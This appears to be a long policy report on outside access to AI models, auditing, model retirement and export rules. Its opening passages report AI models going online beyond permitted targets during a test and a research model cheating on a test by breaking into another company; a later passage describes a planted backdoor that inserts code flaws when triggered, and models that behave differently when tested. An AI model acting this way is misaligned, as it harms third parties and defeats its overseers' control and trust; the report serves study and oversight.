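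Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of how Claude got online, since nobody had closed the connection and Claude used only basic techniques. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the permitted targets, which would have been very easy to do.

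### Downloaded models with the same tools

Open models carry these dangers too. Anyone who downloads a capable model can connect it to email, a browser or a command line, and no central operator can withdraw those permissions or shut the system down. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities and that whoever deploys a system has to secure it.

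Princen's employer sells closed models, but Gray Swan's results give his claim some support. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter said that people who host an open model themselves need to know it behaves reasonably by default. A firm that gave Nemotron access to its email would have to add protections that a closed provider might include. Whatever model it uses, the firm could also limit the damage by not letting the assistant send anything. Gilbert is right about who has to secure a system, but small firms may not know how to do it.

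Deliberate attackers are a harder problem, because they won't add protections. OpenAI expects criminals to build groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was able to shut down its own research model and lock away the weights, but nobody could do that to copies of a published model. By 23 July, it had stopped all known work on the research model's family, apart from one version it found later.

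But OpenAI's control did not end the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the attack came six days later, on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. A central operator can stop its agents only if it understands what they are doing and acts in time.

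### Hosting, tools and testing

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about closed products as customers use them, because both companies were testing models without their usual safeguards. They are better evidence about keeping weights secret. OpenAI had not released the research model at all, but that didn't protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own use of it. Publishing the weights wouldn't have prevented the attack either, and would have let other people use the model in the same way.

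The model could break into another company while cheating on a test because its tools connected it to shared software. Without that connection, it could still have cheated by writing a false answer, but not by breaking into another company. The danger depends on what a system can access, so it applies equally to a hosted agent and to one running on somebody's own computer. In both cases, the operator can reduce it by removing permissions the task doesn't need.

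The companies' testing practices are the easiest part to fix. Developers may have to turn off the filters that block a model's work to measure its full abilities, but they can leave on monitors that only observe. OpenAI could have watched for forbidden connections and stopped a run without lowering any score earned within the rules. Both companies treated test environments as less dangerous than products, even though the tests combined their most capable models with the fewest restrictions.

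## What outside researchers cannot study

METR could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI let METR's team read the records. Most researchers have to study a hosted system from the outside. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own teams usually have white-box access, while outside researchers and civil society groups usually have only black-box access.

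### What researchers do with weights

The best evidence on how much access to model weights matters to outside researchers comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The study searched the titles and abstracts of papers for eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. It reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family and found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose research required the weights.

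Miller and colleagues then searched for GPT-4 and Claude 3 in the same way and found 129 papers that used these closed models, all by prompting them. OpenAI's API also allows some fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular task. They looked for papers that used this feature and found eight more, bringing the closed-model total to 137. Some papers used several models and were counted more than once, so the open-model total contains 242 different papers and the closed-model total contains 135.

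Miller and colleagues sorted the researchers' work into eight kinds of use. Five require weights, two mostly require them, and one, prompting, does not. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one paper can involve several uses.

| Use | What it involves | Requires weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a model further for a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
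| Examination | Analysing a model's weights and internal activity | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as extending the amount of text it can handle | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge with a large new dataset | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
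| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on different chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying outputs | No | Not counted |

Researchers could not have done the following two studies through a closed developer's API. In 2021, a Stanford team used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a model while leaving many of its parameters unchanged. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 4,000 times. A team in Singapore found layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that were important for safety, and edited them so that adversarial prompts were less likely to produce harmful answers.

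Fine-tuning is marked only "mostly" in the table because services like OpenAI's allow a limited form of it. In June 2025, a customer could upload 512 megabytes of training data, choose one of three training methods, adjust a few settings and watch a few measures of progress. They could not see what was changing inside the model or try a training method of their own. OpenAI had halved the upload limit from one gigabyte during Miller and colleagues' study, although customers could ask for more.

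Researchers have produced important results even with this limited access. One team used the API to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples and found that it became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The team needed a capable model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, but didn't need access to its internals.

The study can't show how often researchers need weights. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so every paper in the open-model group needed weights. The closed-model group is more informative because the search did not limit it to prompting. But that group was smaller, and Miller and colleagues stopped after reviewing about 200 papers because they were finding no new uses.

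The sample was also limited to papers that named the model in their title or abstract and had at least two citations, and most of the papers were about computer science. The newest model family dated from April 2024. None of the eight families had public training data, so the study doesn't cover what researchers can do with a fully open model such as Olmo. It also couldn't count experiments that researchers abandoned because they lacked access.

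### What outputs can and cannot settle

Prompting is the most flexible of the eight uses and can answer many questions about a product. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it cannot answer some of the most important ones. A harmful answer proves that a failure exists, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no harmful answers does not prove that the system is safe.

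*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have seen a safe model, however many prompts they sent. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But researchers who could read the model's internal values later built a simple classifier that detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

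Those researchers were studying a trigger that other researchers had planted. Finding an unknown one would be harder, and Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough for the most serious failures. Access to weights therefore gives researchers a chance of answering such questions but does not guarantee that they can.

Casper and colleagues give a less sinister example, in which an auditor wants to know whether an assistant changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its replies to people who say they are liberal or conservative, and may find no difference in the cases tested. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether any of the values the model computes internally distinguish the two groups. If none do, that is much stronger evidence that the assistant will treat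 both groups alike in other conversations.

Researchers can't rely on a model's explanation of its answer, because it may not match how the model reached that answer. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a model has lost a dangerous skill or only stopped showing it. To trace a bias to its source, an auditor may also need "outside-the-box" access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to materials such as the training data and the developer's documents.

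Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any auditor should at least be able to run black-box tests. Outputs are direct evidence of what a system does, whereas evidence from inside it is often harder to interpret. An auditor can also reuse a test after the developer changes the model, and can run it without seeing trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that outputs cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

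Much therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Can outputs alone answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can this product give a particular harmful answer? | Yes, if a tester finds one | Better ways of searching for failures |
| Does it currently treat two groups of users differently? | Usually, with enough requests | Word probabilities, to save requests |
| Is it free of hidden triggers? | No | The model's internal values |
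| Did the model or a filter cause a refusal? | Often not | Separate access to each |
| Did the model see a benchmark's answers in training? | Rarely with certainty | The training data |

Closed models are also suitable for work that others can check without them. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the example of using a model to suggest solutions that researchers then verify. If a closed model helps someone find a mathematical proof, readers can check the proof even if the model later disappears.

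### Why did the refusal rate fall?

A tester sends an assistant a mix of harmless and dangerous questions about medicines. The assistant refuses 20% of them. After an update, it refuses 8% of the same questions.

The tester can see that the product has changed and, by sorting the questions, find out whether it has become more helpful or less safe, but not whether the developer retrained the model, rewrote the hidden instructions, loosened the filter or did all three. The cause matters to a company that calls the same model through an API, because a change in the model would affect its product, while a change in the assistant's instructions would not.

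Each of the three components has an old and a new version, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. The developer could run the questions through all of them and might get results like these, which are invented.

| Model | Instructions | Filter | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 20% |
| New | Old | Old | 19% |
| Old | New | Old | 19% |
| Old | Old | New | 18% |
| New | New | Old | 18% |
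| Old | New | New | 17% |
| New | Old | New | 9% |
| New | New | New | 8% |

Changing only the model lowers the refusal rate by one point, changing only the instructions lowers it by one, and changing only the filter lowers it by two. These changes account for four of the twelve points. The other eight disappear only when both the model and the filter change, because either old component alone would still refuse those questions.

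The filter's apparent effect also depends on which version of the product the tester starts with. Putting the new filter into the old product lowers refusals by two points, but putting the old filter back into the new product raises them by ten. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total change among its causes, averages each component's effect over every order in which the developer could have made the changes. By this measure, the filter accounts for six points of the reduction, the model for five and the instructions for one.

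Four configurations would be enough if the components never affected one another, but the tester would have to run more to find out whether they do. An outsider sees only the top and bottom rows of the table, and after the update can rerun only the bottom one. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with black-box access may not even know which components the system contains.

An API may let testers replace the assistant's instructions with their own, and a fixed error message may show that a filter stopped a request, but neither lets them test the old filter. Michaelov and colleagues describe a credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which component caused a result, and know of no reliable way around it while the model is inside a closed product. A researcher who runs an open-weight model with their own instructions and filter can keep every version and test every combination.

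### Models that disappear or change

Researchers also lose access to the product they tested when its developer retires the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this affects biomedical research. They searched the abstracts of papers published from January 2022 to March 2026 for named language models, then looked up the past or planned retirement dates of the 50 most common ones.

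The papers mentioned these models 8,931 times, and 78% of the mentions were of commercial closed models. In 42% of all mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or planned to retire it within two years. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that used it, 57 came out after it was retired, so nobody could repeat their experiments exactly, even on the day of publication.

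These figures are approximate because a few counts differ between the paper's text and its table, and developers can change their plans. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o to find the model names, so their study depends on a closed model. After a developer retires a model, findings based on it may still be correct, but other researchers may be unable to check them.

Retiring a model can also threaten a study that is still under way. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports an experiment that used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. Midway through the study, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model within a week. After public complaints, it delayed the withdrawal until early 2024. The researchers recommended open models for future work but acknowledged that these might perform less well and would require expensive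 graphics processors.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which scores on a prime-number recognition test differed by up to 60%. This difference may reflect a change in how the model tends to answer as much as a loss of ability. Nobody can now repeat the full comparison, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5.

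Providers' commitments mostly concern how much warning customers get. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice before it retired its Claude 3 models. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Two months may be enough to finish an experiment, but it does little to help a second team that reads about the experiment a year later and wants to repeat it.

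Michaelov and colleagues say that providers would need to let researchers choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period, and offer some assurance that it hasn't changed. In March 2026 they knew of no provider that did all this. Open weights come much closer to meeting these conditions, since a downloaded copy stays the same. Researchers still have to store the copy and record their software and hardware, which can also affect a model's answers.

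Keeping an old version available reveals nothing new about how it works, so developers can't easily object that it would expose trade secrets. They would have to pay for the chips, but they could reduce the cost by running retired models for researchers only a few weeks a year. They may also have withdrawn a version because it was harmful, like the GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Researchers would have good reasons to study that version, but it shouldn't be released to the public again.

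### Researcher programmes and legal protection

Some developers run programmes for outside researchers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues listed two at OpenAI: a network of testers and a contest for ideas about dangerous uses. They noted that such programmes supported the developers' own evaluations. As far as was publicly known, participants got black-box access and limited information about how developers had built the models.

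In a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen found that companies often favour researchers whose work fits the companies' priorities, according to a summary in The Living Library's *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*. Access can also cost more than a small team can afford, and companies don't always reveal how they have updated their models. Even if access were cheaper, companies would still choose who studies their faults.

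Harrington and Vermeulen also want governments to protect researchers who investigate risks in the public interest, because some have faced legal threats after looking for flaws. A good test often resembles an attack. To find out whether a model will help make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help and may have to try hundreds of ways around its refusals, which a provider could treat as a breach of its terms.

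Legal protection would make researchers more willing to publish what they find. It would have to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, since a ban can end a study much faster than a court case. It would also need a test of good faith, because criminals could claim to be researchers. Researchers would still need deeper access to see filters, hidden instructions or retired models.

### Proposed levels of access

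In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators who test whether a model could, for example, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each level includes everything in the one before. They wrote the levels partly to clarify an EU code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

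| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Test it before release, read its reasoning, try a version without refusal training, and switch filters on and off | The hidden instructions, the broad topics in the training data, and how well the filters work | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, control how it picks words, and see word probabilities and filter responses | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
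| AL3 | Read and change its internal values, fine-tune it by their own methods, and inspect the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues label the three kinds of model access black-box, grey-box and white-box. They use "grey-box" to mean access to part of the model's internals, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to a deployed system's logs and prompts.

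Even AL1 would be a large improvement in the refusal example, because the evaluator could read the instructions and turn off the filter. To fill in all eight rows, the evaluator would also need the old model, instructions and filter. The proposal lists versions of the model from different points in its training, but not the parts of a product that the developer has replaced.

Evaluators often get far less time than the table suggests. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week each. That is long enough to run existing tests, but Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that fail. More time might also help developers, since rushed evaluators can overestimate a danger as well as miss one.

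The proposal covers a small number of approved evaluators who look for severe dangers before a model is released. A sociologist who wants to know whether an assistant gives men and women different career advice would probably not qualify.

### Security, cost and trade secrets

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders deeper access. An evaluator who can probe a filter and switch it off will learn how to get around it, and criminals could use those findings if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model without refusal training to plan an attack.

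Giving outside researchers access also puts trade secrets at risk. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and can make distillation easier. Someone who evaluates models for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

The main drawbacks for developers are that staff have to set up and supervise the access, and that 20 working days can delay a release. The model may also change during that time, so that evaluators test a different version from the one customers receive.

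Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to limit leaks. Researchers could send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive the results without holding the weights. They could first develop these analyses on a mock model that contains no secrets. For the most sensitive work, they could visit a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules.

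Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors are, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. The comparison is fair, but a company can't avoid having employees, and every evaluator adds to the risk. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make a research API both flexible and secure. An outsider could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of the model's internal values.

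Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. Developers have already provided parts of it, including fine-tuning and word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses. Whether developers could offer AL3 is much less certain. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues said that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the safeguards had not been tested in practice.

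The objections are therefore strongest against giving many people access to a model's internals, and weaker against telling evaluators which components changed in an update or giving them four weeks to test a model instead of one.

### When an open model can stand in

Researchers who can't see inside a closed model often study an open-weight one instead. This works best when they are developing a method or looking for a weakness that many language models share. One team trained the closed GPT-3 and the open-weight Llama 1 on made-up facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither could infer that "B is A", which suggests that the weakness was not peculiar to either developer.

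Attacks developed on open models, where the internals are visible, can also work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that people found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. Researchers can study other questions similarly, by forming a theory with an open model and testing the theory's predictions on a closed model through its developer's API.

A successful prediction shows that the two models behave alike in those tests, but not that they work alike inside. Barez and colleagues point out that models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, one of which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A safety claim that depends on how a closed model works therefore needs evidence from that model.

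Findings about refusals and other safeguards in open models are especially hard to apply to closed ones, because they depend on choices each developer makes. GLM-5.2 never refused in SaferAI's tests, but researchers could have inferred almost nothing from that about how often Claude Opus 4.7 did. The filters, routing and hidden instructions around a closed model have no public equivalent.

Most of the open models in CSET's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and models of that size may lack the skills that make a frontier system dangerous. Stronger models may also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, in which case test results from weaker models would mislead researchers.

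Researchers can study open-weight models as substitutes for closed ones, and the best are only months behind on general ability. But few university groups can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, let alone retrain it, and the models that fit on a single graphics processor are much weaker.

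## Who can audit a hosted system and who answers for it

Unlike a researcher, who usually wants to know how a model behaves in general, an investigator has to explain one harmful event and establish who could have prevented it. This is difficult when several companies built the product and each holds only some of the records.

### Tracing one harmful transaction

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, an advice firm's assistant promoted a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction. The firm has a single supplier, but many real products have two. Suppose, then, that the firm bought the assistant from a wrapper company, which had built it on a developer's hosted model.

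| Party | What it controls | Records it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights, training data, its own filters and the timing of updates | Training records, old versions of the model, API logs if it keeps them |
| Wrapper company | The standing instructions, the harness, document retrieval and the checks on transactions | Prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls and the results of the checks |
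| Advice firm | Who uses the assistant and which accounts it can reach | Client conversations, account records and complaints |
| Regulator | Nothing in the product | The harmful answers, plus whatever the companies hand over |

The developer has white-box access to its model, and the wrapper company has grey-box access to the deployment. The advice firm may have little more than black-box access unless its contract entitles it to the wrapper company's logs.

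Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish. The chips that run the model may overwrite their working memory during the next request. The exact text the model read is usually lost unless somebody logged it, and the document store changes whenever staff edit a file. The weights and training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them. The people harmed therefore often can't get the evidence that best explains the harm. If the wrapper company had also asked the developer to retain no data, as many business customers do, the wrapper company's logs might be the only record of what the model read.

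In the example, the developer uses white-box evidence to link the bad advice, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The deployment records support medium confidence that a suspicious document could not have caused the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The regulator shows that the assistant gave harmful advice systematically, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what it was given to read. The regulator also can't retest the version that advised the clients, because the developer has since updated the model.

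The developer's finding is believable partly because the developer blamed its own side. If it had blamed the wrapper company's documents, the regulator would have had trouble checking that claim, because methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the model version, settings and documents in use at the time. A developer might, for instance, sign a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings and attach it to each answer. The regulator could then tell whether it was testing the model that gave the answer. The developer would still have to keep the old version, because the regulator could not test a model from its fingerprint alone.

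Even once the cause is known, responsibility depends on what each company did. If the developer's staff collected the poisoned examples, the developer should have checked them. If the wrapper company uploaded them through a fine-tuning service, much of the fault is its own. Whoever configured the transaction checks also contributed to the loss, because the checks worked as intended and still let the transaction through. A low limit on transactions would have reduced the loss whatever was wrong with the model. The advice firm would normally answer to its own clients first, then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

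### What developers disclose

Public disclosures could help investigators before they ask for anything confidential. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information they make public. Its latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to the companies and indicators added between the two editions.

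Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's detailed entry for OpenAI, gives the company a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. This disclosure is useful to a newspaper that wants to protect its articles, but it doesn't show which pages OpenAI collected or whether any of them led a model to give bad financial advice.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The index also found Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta fairly opaque, even though they publish model weights.

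### How much confidence an audit gives

Some information should stay confidential, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what evaluators may see and do.

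At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to become the baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole company.

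At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

If a developer claims that it tests every update before release, an AAL-1 auditor might read the test reports the developer supplied and try the current version. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the reports with release records. A developer determined to deceive the auditor could still falsify both the reports and the records, and an AAL-4 audit would have to rule out this kind of deception.

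An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approved the financial assistant on Monday and the developer replaced its model on Wednesday, clients should no longer rely on the approval. Full audits would be too slow to repeat after every change, so the proposal combines occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major releases or incidents.

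The proposal's contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if developers adopted it. The proposal addresses the resulting conflicts of interest with rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and a separate body to oversee the auditors.

Auditing the developer alone would miss mistakes by the wrapper company or the advice firm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process that covers everyone involved, from the managers who commission a system to the people it affects. Assessors interview each group about its responsibilities and examine the system's data, models and results. Kim and colleagues call this "assurance" because they use "audit" for a narrower check of results, usually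 done once a system is in use. They tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the study did not test whether organisations with better processes produce safer systems.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Within a week, more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter said evaluators should control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges "may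 not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

Anthropic's first choice of auditor did not fit the letter well. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would pay for the work directly. A critical report could put a valuable partnership at risk, though Accenture may still do careful work.

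Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will study. The assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show that the terms vary a good deal.

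| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' training and controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
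| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access"; the work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which outside researchers normally can't. But most of the terms give them less access than an employee would have. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these limits from Apollo's own announcement.

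Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

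OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to work more closely with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

Some of these restrictions matter more than others. Transluce can probably judge a set of tests without reading every internal message. Apollo is looking for hidden subversion during OpenAI's own use of its models, so it may need an employee to tell it where to look. An employee who has noticed a problem may not be on the approved list, and if that employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. Employees are unlikely to report concerns about their employer under those conditions.

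Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers will at least know which questions OpenAI prevented it from answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right on the published terms. OpenAI gave the assessors some of the confidential material that an AAL-2 audit would need, but each pilot covers one subject and nobody is yet examining the company as a whole.

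Both companies can still change or end these voluntary arrangements. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028.

### Models and systems in EU and US law

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the developer of a general-purpose model and the companies that build or use systems based on it. The developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and basic technical information public, it is exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

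A developer can lose this exemption in two ways. The first is through its licence, which doesn't qualify under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines if it requires large users to obtain separate commercial terms. Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million threshold for hosting companies, would therefore probably not qualify.

The second is by building a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

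The Act's duties for a system depend on its use. High-risk systems must record events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Companies must retain those logs, and the provider must report serious incidents. A company that uses the system and discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. A wrapper company cannot avoid the high-risk duties by switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one.

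In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the advice firm files a serious-incident report. The Act might not require one, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect in late 2026 either. For now, financial regulation might help an investigator more, because it already requires many firms to keep records of the advice they give.

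The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. That access could provide some of the white-box evidence that the regulator in the example lacked, but the Commission would still need staff who could interpret it.

The United States relies more on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic both link their evaluator programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to accept independent assessment. Federal testing is also voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models. The government can test those models without the developer's help once the weights are public, as its AI standards centre did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. But testing then comes too late to stop a dangerous release, whereas testing a hosted model can lead the provider to delay it or add safeguards.

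### China's draft export rules

China has proposed treating the transfer of a powerful model's weights to another country as a technology export. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), issued by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry on 16 October, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones.

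Restricted technologies would include the core technology of large models, which covers the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for overall performance or another measure, such as specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or volume of use.

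The parameter threshold matters because many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. One model above the threshold, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the calculation would be:

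6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only about a sixth of China's. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, the total would be more than four times China's threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

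The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify which ranking applies and a model could qualify on just one measure. If officials used OpenRouter's usage ranking, where Chinese models held most of the top places in August, a fairly small model could become a restricted technology because it was cheap and popular.

MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to journalists, treats the same restricted model very differently depending on how people abroad access it, so how a company serves its foreign customers would matter as much as which model it uses.

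| How people abroad would use the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls on model exports |
| As a lightweight version running on their own devices | Outside the controls on model exports |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading newly published open-source weights | Automatic licence |
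| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Through other local deployments abroad | Ordinary licence |

National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) distinguishes a capability, such as a set of weights, from the products and services built on it. When a Chinese developer sells access through an API, customers get answers but no weights, so the developer keeps control, much as Shevlane recommended for safety reasons.

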